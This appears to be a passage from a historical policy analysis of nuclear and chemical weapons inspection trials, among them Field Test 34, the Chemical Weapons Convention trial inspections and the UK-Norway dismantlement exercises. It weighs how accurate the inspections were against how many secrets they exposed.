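The final report describes the 4 percent detection rate as "a substantial risk for the evader" and suggests it would probably deter a host. Elsewhere it concludes that a host can easily deceive inspectors in a laboratory it controls. These two judgments are hard to reconcile, though the first has some merit.

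A state that cheated throughout a large transfer would have to falsify many analyses, and each one would add to the risk of detection. With a 4 percent chance of detection, cheating has a negative expected value for the host if the penalty is more than 24 times the gain from a successful evasion (0.96 ÷ 0.04). A government might well put the penalty higher than that if exposure would wreck a treaty and start a new arms race. In the test, a team got credit only if it identified the right sample and gave the right reason, whereas in a real inspection a vague suspicion might lead to a second look.

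But the 4 percent figure mostly reflects the hosts' carelessness. When the doctored equipment worked as planned, it fooled the inspectors, and the hosts improved as the weeks passed. The final report describes the staged evasions as relatively unsophisticated, and a government planning a real deception would rehearse it and use better methods. Three of the seven detections also came from a single faulty instrument.

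Catching a host cheating would not necessarily settle the matter, because the host could blame an odd reading on a broken instrument. In Field Test 34, a broken instrument revealed the evasion.

The inspection teams carried out 504 steps of analysis, of which 317 involved no cheating. The report's main volume omits how often inspectors wrongly alleged evasion in those 317. If they did so 4 percent of the time, their accusations would have carried no information. A host would then have had little to fear from an accusation, because it could point to the inspectors' record of false ones.

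The 4 percent therefore gives little reason to be confident in deterrence. It supports the more modest conclusion that a complicated deception involving many people and machines will sometimes go wrong.

### Counting the secrets

Unusually, Field Test 34 measured how much classified information inspections could reveal as well as how accurate they were. Classification specialists from the AEC attended every inspection and listed each classified fact that the inspectors could have learned. The work took about 28 months of staff time. The hosts did not try to protect classified information, because the organizers wanted to know what the unmodified procedure would reveal.

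| Access level | Classified items exposed in the whole process | Items exposed by inspecting the weapons | Estimated total in a special facility | Experts' average rating of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 2 | 1 | 8.6 |
| 2 | 41 | 4 | 3 | 18.1 |
| 3 | 60 | 6 | 5 | 27.4 |
| 4 | 112 | 58 | 59 | 97.2 |

Until X-rays were used, the plants leaked far more information than the weapons did. At level 1, 21 of the 34 items came from the walking tours and only 2 from viewing the weapons. Tools and fixtures had been shaped to fit particular parts, so their dimensions revealed those of the parts. Empty shipping containers were unclassified on their own, but a knowledgeable visitor could still learn something from them about what they were made to hold.

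Between levels 3 and 4, the number of exposed items rose by 52, almost entirely because of X-rays, while the share of fakes that inspectors caught rose by only 9 percentage points. Between levels 1 and 2, that share had risen by 37 points with 7 more items exposed. By this count, open doors and Geiger counters improved detection much more per exposed item than X-rays did.

#### What a count of secrets leaves out

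The number of items is a rough measure, partly because it counts routes as well as facts. If inspectors could learn the same fact at Pantex and again at Paducah, the specialists listed it twice. The 112 items at the highest level of access covered 60 different facts, and the 34 at the lowest covered 33. Someone trying to prevent leaks needs the full list, because each route has to be closed separately, but the number of different facts is more useful for judging the damage to national security.

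The specialists searched the inspectors' notes, sketches and photographs and found only 56 percent of the exposed items in them. Inspectors with cameras captured more. A foreign government could send people who knew better what to look for, so the specialists' full list of exposed items is a safer basis for a host's planning.

Finally, some secrets are worth much more than others. The organizers asked a group of anonymous experts to rate how valuable the information from each access level would be to a foreign country. Their average rating for level 4 was 11 times that for level 1, while the number of exposed items only tripled. The untested fifth level, with full access to the disassembly, averaged 445.2, although a few extremely high ratings pulled up that average. Weapon designers tended to give high ratings to design features, and intelligence experts to features that could help an enemy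 develop countermeasures. The experts thought the information added by X-rays would be worth more to the Soviet Union than the information added by radiation detectors, but less to a country without nuclear weapons.

The ratings make level 2 look less attractive than the simple count did, because the expected harm doubled between levels 1 and 2 even though only two more items were revealed by the weapons themselves. AEC staff went further and judged that even a portable Geiger counter had revealed extremely sensitive information about some of the weapons.

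#### The special facility

Since most leaks at the lower levels came from the plants, the final report proposed a building designed for the purpose. Workers there would use tools that fitted many kinds of weapon and so revealed nothing about any one of them. They would cover telltale features on the casings, melt or crush the ordinary parts before inspectors saw them, stir the ashes of the explosives, and blend the uranium to hide its original composition. The report estimated that these precautions would reduce the number of classified items exposed by level 1 access from 34 to one.

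At level 4 the building would help much less, and 59 items would still be revealed, because an X-ray shows the inside of a weapon wherever it is taken. The final report therefore recommended level 1 access for a government that prioritized secrecy, but stated that inspectors would then have very little confidence that the weapons were real. It recommended complete access for near certainty, and left the choice to policymakers.

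Nobody tested level 3 access in a special facility, which looks like a good compromise on paper. It would expose about five items, and inspectors at level 3 were right in 75 percent of their calls. However, those inspectors saw unmasked weapons, and masking might have lowered their accuracy. The five items would also come mostly from looking inside the weapons and measuring their radiation, which AEC staff considered especially revealing.

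Researchers have since looked for ways to inspect warheads accurately without revealing secrets. The Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads* describes two proposals. In 2014 Alexander Glaser and colleagues suggested beaming neutrons at a warhead using equipment that never measures the secret information. Their calculations indicated that inspectors would notice if someone had removed material. In 2016 R. Scott Kemp and colleagues proposed a method that checks an object's shape and composition but scrambles the result physically, without relying on electronics or software. If such methods work against a determined host, inspectors could have the accuracy of high access while learning few secrets. No treaty has needed them so far. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) points out that agreements between Washington and Moscow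 have largely limited missiles and bombers, and that the inspection rules for those would not be enough to monitor warheads.

### The Atomic Energy Commission's doubts

The AEC provided the plants, the real weapons and much of the labor, but its staff had never thought the test worthwhile. A month after the last inspection, in a memorandum of 21 November 1967 since published by the Federation of American Scientists, the staff praised the test's organization but still considered it "of doubtful value" for two reasons.

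One argument was that it did not matter whether the weapons were real. The government had decided that the proposal was meant to move agreed amounts of uranium and plutonium out of military use. If the Soviet Union delivered 40,000 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium and stopped making more, it would have that much less for bombs, even if fake weapons had gone into the disassembly building.

This is a good argument against worrying too much about fakes. But it also makes the laboratory results the most important part of the test, because verification then depends on measuring the material correctly, which is where the inspectors performed worst. The memorandum's main observations cover the weapons and the plants but not the laboratories.

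The argument also leaves out why Goldberg had added the public destruction of weapons, which was to show that the proposal was real disarmament. A state with plenty of spare uranium could have met its quota from storage, destroyed dummies and kept every weapon it had. Other governments would hardly have accepted this once they learned of it, so inspectors' ability to recognize a fake did matter for the diplomatic purpose.

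The staff's other reason was that they expected the test to produce few surprises, if any, and afterward they thought they had been right. They were right about the broad results. Anyone could have guessed that inspectors with more access would catch more fakes and learn more secrets, and the designers' forecasts for the fakes were fairly accurate. The staff had wanted a special facility from the start, and wrote that the test had strengthened their conviction.

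But the designers had wrongly assumed that inspectors would pass every real weapon. At level 1, the inspectors judged 15 percent of them to be fake. A procedure with that error rate would produce disputes even between two states that were both complying. The organizers could not have discovered this error rate without including real weapons in the batches.

The weighing also went wrong. Inspectors were supposed to check that the host held nothing back by comparing the weight of the weapons going in with the weight of everything coming out. Unreliable scales, different record-keeping at different plants and arithmetic mistakes caused discrepancies in the totals. The largest discrepancy was about 3 percent of a batch's weight, which nearly equaled the weight of all the fissile material recovered from a batch. A host could therefore have kept almost all of the uranium and plutonium without causing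 a larger imbalance than the inspectors' own errors did.

One team collected a tiny sample of radioactive material in a work area that the plant had already cleaned, and analysis of it revealed a classified fact. The final report warned that inspectors could carry away such particles on their shoes or clothing without their escorts noticing.

The AEC staff and the final report also disagreed about whether anyone could be certain a weapon was real. The staff thought the only way to be sure was to fire it, which they did not consider sensible. The final report said that complete access and detailed laboratory examination would be enough. The specialists' perfect scores at the fifth level lend some support to this, but only on paper.

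On balance, the staff were right that the test did little to change the basic choice between secrecy and confidence. But they undervalued what it showed about the procedure, such as the false accusations, the useless weight records and the contaminated work area. Cliff and colleagues reviewed several decades of such work and likewise found that field exercises expose weaknesses that can go unnoticed in paper studies.

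The planning, testing and analysis took about 43 staff-years, yet *Once Upon a Time the US Led the World* (Aftergood, 2005) calls the test "scarcely a footnote" in the history of nuclear weapons. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency recommended that American teams run another full test before any foreign inspectors arrived, using the actual treaty facilities, the agreed procedures and the specific types of weapon to be destroyed. It explained that Field Test 34 had shown that "all problems cannot be anticipated".

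## Trial inspections for the Chemical Weapons Convention

From 1988 to 1991, at least 18 states held trial inspections for the Chemical Weapons Convention at working chemical factories, ammunition depots and even nuclear weapons sites. They were still negotiating the convention, and some of what they learned went into its text, whereas the agreement rehearsed in Field Test 34 was never signed. Governments learned a lot from the trials about protecting secrets during an inspection. The trials produced much less evidence on whether inspectors would detect cheating, because most of the hosts whose trials are known in detail had no violation to hide.

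### Why negotiators asked for trials

The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, then a forum of 40 states, was drafting a ban on chemical weapons. The ban had to cover the chemical industry, because some ingredients of chemical weapons also go into medicines, resins and pigments. The draft, known as the "rolling text", therefore sorted chemicals into lists called schedules. Schedule 1 held the most dangerous, including the weapon agents. Schedule 2 held chemicals that had legitimate industrial uses but could also be used in a weapons program. A factory that made a Schedule 2 chemical would have to declare it and accept routine inspections.

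In the summer of 1988, the committee drafting the treaty proposed that interested states try out these inspections at home. According to papers published by the Conference on Disarmament (1989), the committee wanted to know whether the draft rules realistically allowed inspectors to confirm that declared factories were not being used for banned purposes. Sweden provided a standard outline for the reports, which made the trials easier to compare.

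The draft also provided for challenge inspections, at undeclared sites as well as declared ones. These raised a different worry, since a challenge could bring foreign inspectors into a missile plant or a command post. Britain had proposed in 1986 that, in exceptional cases, a challenged state with real secrets at stake could offer other ways of showing that it complied. In October 1988 it began a series of practice challenge inspections to see how this would work. Archie Hamilton, a defense minister, told Parliament that no other country had started practical work on the subject earlier (Hansard 1990).

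Many more trials followed. The Conference on Disarmament (1990) listed 17 reports of trials that year, and its *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (1991) listed another 13. Judging mainly by their titles, 11 of the 30 reports describe routine inspections and 19 describe challenge inspections. There were more than 30 inspections in all, because some reports cover several and the two lists leave out the earliest ones. The hosts included members of both Cold War alliances as well as Egypt, India, Iran and Yugoslavia. Three pairs of countries held joint trials: Canada and the Netherlands, Britain and Germany, and Poland and the Soviet Union.

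These are the trials described below:

| Host | Date | Site | Staged violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | February 1989 | Chemical plant | None reported |
| France | March 1989 | Chemical plant | Small diversion, found |
| Belgium | Early 1989 | Undeclared chemical plant | None reported |
| West Germany | August 1989 | Air force ammunition depot | None reported |
| Britain | October 1988–1990 | Six government sites | None reported |

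### Routine trials in chemical plants

The West German plant made a Schedule 2 chemical on equipment it also used for about 30 other products. Five inspectors could finish their work there in one day, 9 February 1989, because they had visited on 24 January to agree on the inspection's boundaries, where to take samples and how to handle confidential information. The firm let them read some confidential papers on condition that these stayed locked up on its premises. It withheld other data, such as the reaction's temperature and pressure.

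The inspectors' main tool was a mass balance, which compares what goes into a process with what comes out. If a recipe turns two tonnes of raw material into one tonne of product, a plant that bought 100 tonnes of raw material should be able to account for about 50 tonnes of product in its warehouse or sales records. If it can account for only 45, ten tonnes of raw material are unaccounted for. In the trial, the inspectors compared the declared quantities with purchase receipts, sales lists, weight cards and the plant's diary, in which the firm had hidden the details of the process. The figures agreed within the technical margin of error.

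The inspectors also chose samples at random and watched the analysis in three laboratories. To look for Schedule 1 chemicals, they mixed the samples and tested the mixture for phosphorus, arsenic, sulfur, chlorine and aromatic carbon compounds. According to the management, the declared materials contained none of these. Nerve agents contain phosphorus, and mustard gas contains sulfur and chlorine, so a clean result was evidence against weapons production. The test also revealed little about the plant's chemistry. But the result applied only to what was in the plant that day. The plant made the Schedule 2 chemical for a few weeks a year, had about ten times the capacity it needed for that, and could switch to another product within a week.

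France tested its procedure against a staged violation. The host plant made no Schedule 2 chemical, so the players treated one of its ordinary products as if it were on the list. Three inspectors spent two days on the inspection, and the whole exercise took seven days, including preparation and evaluation. In the scenario, the plant was making more of an intermediate, a chemical produced partway through the process, than it had declared, and it was diverting a small amount. The inspectors found the discrepancy, and a plant representative explained it as an undeclared sale to meet market demand, the sort of innocent explanation a real host might offer.

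The discovery apparently did not depend on chemical analysis. The plant's laboratory was too busy to test samples in time, so the inspectors took air samples instead, but the results arrived after the inspection had ended. The inspectors did have stock records covering 14 months, figures for the standard consumption of materials at each stage, and older monthly returns that they had requested. France told the Conference on Disarmament that it had needed returns from several years to check averages and possible discrepancies in output.

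One detection in one attempt is compatible with almost any detection rate. In addition, the four members of the French control team wrote the scenario and then helped the inspectors request information, so they may have steered the inspectors toward the missing material, intentionally or not.

#### Could a host falsify the books?

West Germany and France drew different conclusions about records. The West German report held that significant manipulation was virtually impossible in this case because a large chemical company's documents are linked in so many ways. A forger would have to alter the receipts, weight cards, batch yields and sales lists so that they still agreed. The report did not extend this conclusion to small firms or isolated production units.

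The French report described its own planted discrepancy as relatively easy to detect and warned that inspectors might miss a systematic diversion with parallel accounts. If a facility leaves both the extra raw material and the extra product out of its books, the mass balance shows no discrepancy.

France's caution is better supported. The West German trial could not show how hard it would be to falsify the records, because the host had not asked anyone to try. Both firms also withheld the names of their suppliers and customers, which ruled out the simplest outside check, comparing each plant's records with those of the companies it traded with. They did name the countries they had shipped the product to, and France suggested that the authorities there could check the deliveries.

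Both countries also recognized a larger problem, that a company could make a banned chemical in another building on the same site. France said that its trial had not addressed this. West Germany suggested tracking quantities across the whole site, which would provide better evidence than a technical inspection of one unit.

Belgium chose a plant outside the declaration system to test whether inspectors could confirm that it made no scheduled chemicals. Two scientists, with a diplomat observing, spent a day there after giving five days' notice. They compared the day's production plan with the instructions and reports at each reactor. The firm's main laboratory, 20 kilometers away, analyzed samples to see whether the product matched the paperwork. The team concluded that inspectors could establish what the plant was making.

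The Belgian report also found two ways to fool the inspectors. The firm's computer listed chemicals by code number, so an operator who entered a nonsense code could make it report that a chemical was absent. The inspectors would have had to search the whole warehouse to be sure, and they did not have time. A laboratory operator could also have shown them the spectrum of a different substance, the kind of trick that had worked in Field Test 34. An inspector was not always present during the analysis, and the report recommended that every team include a trained analytical chemist. It also suggested dividing each sample into three sealed parts, so that a second laboratory could repeat a disputed test and a third part would remain if the disagreement continued.

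#### What the companies worried about

The companies accepted a good deal of scrutiny as long as their papers stayed on the premises. The French inspectors wrote in notebooks with numbered pages, which the plant collected at the end of each day, and a plant representative checked their outside communications. The Belgian firm worried that inspectors might later leave the inspectorate and work for a competitor.

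None of the three inspections seriously disrupted production, but they took a lot of staff time. France estimated that supervisors had spent the equivalent of three months of a plant manager's work on the preparations and the inspection. A treaty that required this every year at thousands of plants would be expensive. Part of the effort went into a detailed agreement for the individual plant. *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greco, 1991) reports that the chemical industry strongly supported such agreements but Sweden proposed dropping them, partly to reduce costs.

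### Six hours at an air force depot

A challenge inspection gives both sides much less time to prepare. West Germany tried one in August 1989 at an air force ammunition depot, giving the depot a few days' warning. According to the Federal Republic of Germany's *Report on a trial challenge inspection* (1990), the depot covered about 150 hectares and had some 35 ammunition stores and service buildings, an administrative area, and several road and rail gates. The inspection team had two chemical weapons specialists, an expert on depot organization and two safety experts. An officer played the observer whom the challenging state would send.

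After arriving, the team leader asked the depot commander to close every gate except the main one. The commander briefed the inspectors from a plan of the site, and they questioned him intensively, partly to see whether his answers suggested concealment. The escort refused to discuss matters such as manpower and guards because they had nothing to do with chemical weapons.

The inspectors then toured the site by bus and marked on the plan what they wanted to see. They looked at the staff's clothing and equipment, unusual features of buildings, the treatment of liquid waste and any stunted vegetation. They continued on foot through the administrative area, randomly checking places such as the medical station, the workshops and the scrapyard. A depot that held nerve gas would normally need rescue and decontamination equipment, and its staff would take unusual safety precautions. The inspectors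 said these indirect signs had given them an "unexpectedly clear" first impression before they looked at any ammunition.

In the ammunition area, the inspectors split into two groups and examined the repair unit, the goods depot and two ammunition stores. They left sealed ammunition containers closed. The team's ammunition experts explained how mobile equipment could distinguish a chemical shell from an explosive one without opening it, for example by X-ray or by using a stethoscope to detect liquid inside. The team ended the inspection after about six hours because it expected to learn nothing more significant.

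The Federal Republic of Germany concluded that inspectors could dispel a suspicion of chemical weapons "with sufficient certainty" and without relying on sensitive information. The trial only partially supports this. The inspectors entered two stores, and the technical part of the procedure was still largely untested, as the report recommended a practical trial of the mobile equipment and sample analysis. The indirect signs were useful at a depot that had no chemical weapons and whose staff had no reason to hide anything. A cheating host with several days' warning could have removed the protective clothing and coached the staff. The organizers could have tested whether the inspectors would still notice something by placing a few dummy chemical shells in one of the stores and telling the commander to conceal them.

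### Britain's six practice inspections

Britain held its first trial inspections at two ordinary ammunition depots, in October 1988 and March 1989, before moving to more secret sites. Hamilton told Parliament in November 1990 that the two-year program of six inspections at government sites was complete. Britain had already given the negotiators in Geneva its 25-page analysis of the results, *Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1990), that July.

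The first two trials exposed problems that arise before inspectors reach any building. One was where to draw the perimeter around the area covered by the challenge. Britain told the Conference on Disarmament that a request should identify the site by name, description and map coordinates, because a vague request would lead to arguments over access. Britain had not yet worked out how to treat a neighboring site that turned out to be closely connected with the requested one.

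The length of notice was another problem, because even in 48 hours a depot could ship out considerable quantities of ammunition. The British suggested sending an advance party to seal the site as soon as a state issued a challenge, although they expected practical difficulties. They also doubted that five inspectors could guard the exits of a large site day and night while carrying out the inspection, and recommended support staff and physical seals on the gates. The West German trial at the air force depot led to a similar request for support staff.

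#### How random selective access began

In the early British trials, inspectors had to fight for access inside the sites "inch by inch", according to *Inspections on Request* (Cooper, 1990), an article by a technical adviser to the British delegation. This frustrated them, especially when a building they had worked hard to enter turned out to be empty. They became more suspicious and demanded more access, so the hosts' caution was making their secrets harder to protect.

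The British responded with a procedure they called random selective access. The host limits how many places the inspectors may enter, and the inspectors choose which ones. At a Royal Air Force station that stored nuclear weapons, the host team offered access to 20 percent of the visible storage bunkers. After choosing, the inspectors waited while the hosts masked sensitive features inside. The hosts' representatives were checked as they entered and left, so that nobody could use the delay to remove evidence. Some of the chosen bunkers did contain nuclear weapons. The inspectors did not yet have portable equipment that could show, without opening a weapon, that its payload was not chemical.

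The hosts then applied the idea to a single building at a site that designed and produced components for nuclear weapons. They divided it into about 40 zones, which did not always follow the walls, and let the inspectors choose up to 20 percent of them. They shrouded sensitive objects and areas in each zone, reasoning that anything under a shroud was too small to matter for the chemical treaty. In the most secret zones they drew smaller subzones and again let the inspectors choose a percentage. According to Cooper, the team could not work out the building's purpose or the types and quantities of material in it, even though one of the inspectors was a nuclear scientist.

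#### The odds of finding something

Cooper argues that because the hosts could not predict the inspectors' choice, the offer itself practically ruled out chemical weapons anywhere in the building. The argument depends on how much risk a guilty host would take. If inspectors choose 8 of 40 zones at random and one zone contains evidence, they have a 20 percent chance of choosing that zone. The chance of choosing at least one such zone rises to 36 percent if two zones contain evidence, 69 percent if five do, and 92 percent if ten do, but the inspectors would still have to recognize the evidence.

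Random selection therefore works well against a large stockpile or a production line that fills much of a building, but much less well against a small laboratory. If the evidence fits into one subzone and the inspectors may enter a fifth of the zones and then a fifth of the subzones in each, their chance of reaching it falls to 4 percent. The rule about shrouds has a similar weakness, since an object too small to be a chemical bomb could still be a flask of nerve agent.

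Inspectors can improve these odds by using what they already know, for example by choosing a zone with unusual ventilation or one mentioned in an intelligence report. But the host decides what percentage to offer, and a guilty host can cite secrecy to keep it low.

#### Why good relations can mislead

Cooper recommends that hosts decide beforehand the smallest part of each site they need to hide. They can start with a restrictive offer and relax it step by step until they reach that limit. If they explain themselves well and readily grant reasonable requests, inspectors are likely to become more considerate about unrelated secrets and may leave sooner.

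This is good advice for an honest host, but a dishonest one could follow it too, and inspectors who have come to trust their hosts might stop looking too early. John Walker of the British Foreign Office summarized the lessons of the British trials at a workshop (proceedings in Tucker 2002, *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*). He reported that too much helpfulness from the hosts also made inspectors suspicious, because they felt they were being led. Walker advised inspection teams to keep possible evasion in mind throughout, because important clues are easy to miss.

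Britain then held two joint practice inspections with Germany, which they reported in February 1991, and a series at civil chemical plants, which it reported that June. East Germany proposed inspecting in increasingly intrusive stages, moving to the next only if the results required it. Greco notes that the United States tested this approach in two trials. Inspecting in stages could spare an innocent host the most intrusive measures, but a host that knew the procedure might concentrate on passing the early stages.

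### Two readings of the results

Supporters of the treaty took the trials as proof that a state can protect its secrets without defeating an inspection. According to Greco, Britain concluded from four trials with random selective access that inspectors could effectively check even a site with nuclear weapons without learning anything confidential. This mattered in Geneva because some developing countries cited national security as a reason to resist intrusive inspections, and the American government was moving toward a limited right to refuse them. If Britain could admit inspectors to a building where it made nuclear weapon components, other states would find it harder to argue that a site was too secret for any access. Walker later stated as a rule that no building is so sensitive that its owner cannot provide some form of access.

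One objection is that the hosts wanted the trials to succeed and graded themselves. In a national trial, one government chose the site, supplied both teams and wrote the report. Hamilton told Parliament that the British program was meant to test "our ability to demonstrate compliance" while protecting security interests. That is a sensible aim for a country that expects to comply, but it doesn't include testing whether inspectors could expose one that was violating the convention. The joint trials were somewhat more independent, although the foreign partners were usually allies.

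Secrecy and inspection are compatible only if managed access both protects secrets and leaves inspectors able to detect a violation. The evidence is stronger for the first than for the second. The British trials tested the protection of secrets, because the inspectors included someone qualified to recognize what the hosts were hiding, but this was a weaker test than the full count of exposed secrets in Field Test 34. Of the trials described above, only the French one is known to have staged a violation, and that plant gave its inspectors extensive records and was far less secret than a nuclear weapons site.

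The host governments' reports also disclosed weaknesses in the inspections, so they were more than advertising. France volunteered that parallel accounts might have defeated its inspectors, Belgium described how to trick inspectors with a computer, and Britain admitted that a depot could ship out ammunition before inspectors arrived. These admissions are more credible than the hosts' favorable verdicts, because a government that wanted its trial to look successful had no motive to invent them.

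### From the trials to the treaty text

Managed access is the clearest example of a practice that moved from the trials into the treaty. By 1991 the draft procedures for challenge inspections included it, and Greco connects it with the British proposal for random selective access. To protect sensitive places, the final convention allows an inspected state to take measures such as removing papers from offices, shrouding equipment, logging off computers and asking inspectors to select a percentage or number of buildings to inspect. Cooper had described all of these in December 1990, about two years before the convention opened for signature. The convention also allows the inspected state to limit sample analysis to the presence or absence of listed chemicals, much as the West German plant had done with its yes-or-no tests.

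In March 1989, the month of its trial, France submitted a paper on confidential information, and the negotiators accepted its proposal for a separate annex on the subject. By 1991 they were considering four classes of information, the strictest of which could never leave the inspected site. The 1988 draft had already provided for keeping some papers under lock at the plant. The West German and French plants tried this with locked containers and showed that inspectors could work under such a rule.

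The convention's timing rules are stricter than those of many of the trials. It requires only 12 hours' notice of a challenge inspection, compared with the few days that the West German depot had and the 48 hours that worried the British. The shorter notice addresses the British concern, although their report alone does not show that it persuaded the negotiators. The inspection may last up to 84 consecutive hours, unless the host agrees to an extension. This is far longer than the six hours at the depot, but inspectors could use up the time quickly at a large site whose staff did not cooperate.

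The perimeter remained contentious. In July 1991 Australia, Britain, Japan and the United States proposed that the inspectors and the host agree on it before an inspection, and that no decision be final without the host's approval. According to Greco, this was the most criticized part of their proposal. A host with the last word could draw the perimeter to exclude a suspicious building, and even careful random selection inside it would then be useless.

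### After the treaty took effect

The convention entered into force on 29 April 1997 and created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to carry out the inspections. Tucker reported in August 2002 that no member had yet requested a challenge inspection, and no request since then is publicly known. The United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the treaty, and Cuba had accused the United States of a violation at its Guantanamo Bay base, but neither accuser asked for an inspection.

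Tucker lists several reasons a government might not request a challenge inspection. A request might reveal intelligence sources, cause political damage or provoke a challenge in return. The inspectors would also be unlikely to find undeniable proof, such as shells filled with nerve agent, and might come back with only a pattern of discrepancies. Some officials and analysts feared that the right to request these inspections would lose its deterrent effect if nobody ever used it.

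Members instead continued to practice, and by 2002 Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland, Britain and the United States had all held trial challenge inspections. OPCW representatives took part in some of them. The American rehearsal at Dugway in August 2018 was a later example. But the trials up to 2002 used teams of about ten inspectors, and Tucker warned that a large military or industrial site might need many more.

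In May 2002, 28 experts from eight countries met in Washington to work through such a case on paper. In the scenario, the OPCW would need 30 inspectors for a suspected chemical complex of about 700 acres in a fictional state. Two airlines had daily flights to the country, with ten free seats on each, so the full team could not travel on the same day. The OPCW's only separate budget for the inspection was an account for analyzing samples, and paying for the inspection would have meant cutting back that year's routine inspections of the chemical industry.

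## Warhead dismantlement exercises from the UK–Norway Initiative onward

Since 2008, several groups of governments have rehearsed inspecting the dismantlement of a nuclear warhead, an inspection that no treaty has yet required. In these exercises, inspectors from one fictional country follow a warhead through a plant in another without learning how the warhead works. The exercises have exposed many practical faults, such as seals that peeled off walls and a laptop in the wrong room. But the fullest public accounts describe no staged cheating, so they give no detection rate.

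### How Norway came to play a nuclear power

In 2005 Britain offered to work with other governments on ways to verify nuclear disarmament, and Norway accepted. Early in 2007, experts from four Norwegian laboratories met officials from the British Ministry of Defence and scientists from the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which makes Britain's warheads. According to the UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), this was the first time a nuclear-armed state and a state without nuclear weapons had tried to collaborate on this research. VERTIC, a London organization that studies verification, joined as an independent observer. Cliff and colleagues wrote VERTIC's account.

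The Non-Proliferation Treaty complicated the collaboration because it forbids nuclear-armed members to help other states acquire nuclear weapons and forbids the others to seek such help. The planners therefore reversed the roles for the first two exercises, with Norway playing the nuclear-armed host and Britain playing the inspectors. The Norwegian hosts knew no warhead secrets, so they could not reveal any, and each side saw the problem from the other's position. States without advanced AI could host trials of an AI agreement for similar reasons.

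The planners held both exercises in Norway and designed the mock weapons plant from simple elements that any such plant might contain. They replaced plutonium with cobalt-60, a radioactive material that gives off strong gamma rays but cannot fuel a bomb. Because of these precautions, the Norwegians had to decide for themselves which invented details to protect, so the exercises could not show whether a real plant would leak secrets.

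In the scenario, the Kingdom of Torland had declared it would dismantle its last ten "Odin" bombs, and it invited the Republic of Luvania to watch it dismantle one. The dismantlement would be complete when the bomb's pit, the core of nuclear material, was in a monitored store. The planners wrote histories for both countries, a record of Torland's nuclear tests, and a procedure setting out each side's rights, but the inspectors and hosts had to negotiate the rest.

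### December 2008: the familiarization visit

On the first visit, the British inspectors toured the plant and negotiated what they could do when they returned. They wanted two independent safeguards at every point, so that one would remain if the other failed. They also told the hosts that Luvania would accept only a plan that could withstand international scrutiny, and that success depended on how far Torland cooperated. Privately, the British players felt that Luvania's reputation would suffer badly if Torland fooled it.

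The hosts made concessions mainly where they saw no risk to security. They preferred to agree "in principle", which let them back out later. A host has good reason to delay a final decision until it can judge all the requests together, because facts that are harmless separately can reveal a secret when an inspector combines them.

One refusal shows how hard it was to read the other side's motives. The inspectors asked to measure the bomb outside its container, arguing that this would prove they were not measuring some other object. The hosts refused because they suspected the inspectors wanted a longer look at the weapon's shape. Cliff and colleagues report that the inspectors admitted this was part of their reason.

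The two teams left with a draft agreement, but it lacked detail in several places. There was no time to negotiate again, so the planners filled the gaps themselves and issued the results as minutes of an imaginary meeting. Many of the British players later admitted they had not read the minutes. When the inspectors returned in June, many details still needed agreement before they could start work.

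### June 2009: the monitoring visit

The dismantlement took several days. First the inspectors swept the rooms with hand-held gamma and neutron detectors to make sure nobody had hidden radioactive material there. They sealed possible exits from the inside and from then on checked every person, tool and container that crossed the boundary. The only exceptions were sealed containers that the host declared to hold the bomb or its parts.

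The hosts took the bomb apart out of the inspectors' sight and presented the containers after each stage. The inspectors used the information barrier, the device with a green and a red lamp, on the container that was supposed to hold the pit. They checked every other container with ordinary detectors and let it leave only if they found no radiation. A green light on one container and no radiation from the rest meant the pit had probably not left in the wrong container. Using both gamma and neutron detectors made it harder for a host to hide material behind shielding.

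The barrier consisted of a germanium radiation detector and a battery-powered electronic unit made of standard commercial parts. Before use, inspectors could ask the host to swap any module and could take the removed one away to examine. The software was set to detect cobalt-60, which stood in for weapons-grade plutonium. The inspectors used the barrier four times, and it showed a green light each time.

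Those four results are weak evidence of the barrier's error rate. Both countries had tested their prototypes beforehand, but during the exercise every container held the right source, so the barrier was never tested on one it should have rejected.

#### What went wrong

Some of the seals began to peel off the painted walls. Others were in awkward places where the inspectors struggled to photograph the glitter pattern, and vehicles were almost impossible to seal satisfactorily. Applying and checking so many seals took a long time. The hosts had also shrouded tools they needed for the dismantlement, and the inspectors could not seal anything in use. A shroud could have hidden a shielded container for smuggling out the pit.

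A plant employee who knew nothing about the exercise pulled on a sealed door. The inspectors had planned two safeguards, and the second, a set of simulated surveillance cameras, showed what had happened. Because the cameras weren't real, the episode tested the idea of a backup but not the equipment.

Torland, the host, had too few people to escort the inspectors and help them at the same time. Under the agreement, Torland's staff were to take all the measurements while the inspectors watched. Because of a misunderstanding, the inspectors took the measurements themselves, sometimes with no escort present. Cliff and colleagues conclude that Torland lost control of a major part of the process. Torland still reported that its national security had not suffered.

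#### What the inspectors concluded

The inspectors reported "a high degree of confidence" that the objects declared as the Odin bomb and its containers had moved through the declared process. They called Torland's cooperation exemplary. They did not conclude that Torland had dismantled an Odin bomb, because none of their measurements could show that the declared object was a bomb of that type.

Specialists call this the initialization problem. If the host supplied a dummy at the beginning, a perfect chain of custody would show only that the inspectors had tracked the same dummy throughout. In Field Test 34 the inspectors had tried to recognize fakes directly, but the British inspectors had only the barrier and partly blacked-out documents with dates, dimensions and serial numbers, which a host could easily forge. A few of the British inspectors also got a look at the outer casing.

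The barrier could not fill this gap. It checked whether the declared material was present, and Torland had not declared how much the bomb contained. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the American agency responsible for nuclear warheads, points out that such a measurement shows only that some material is where it should be. A host could remove part of the plutonium and still get a green light if enough remained to trigger it.

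Cliff and colleagues suggest starting the chain of custody earlier, for example when soldiers remove a warhead from its missile. A warhead on a deployed missile is more likely to be genuine than one that arrives at a plant in a closed container. Starting earlier would reduce the problem, but it would also bring inspectors to military bases, where there are other secrets to protect.

The inspectors' high confidence therefore applied to a narrow question, and even there it deserves some caution. Cliff and colleagues write that no one practiced evasion, and they think the hosts' openness contributed to the inspectors' confidence. The UK-Norway Initiative acknowledged "obvious weaknesses" in both the inspection methods and the host's security, although both teams felt confident they had met their obligations.

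#### The information barrier after 2009

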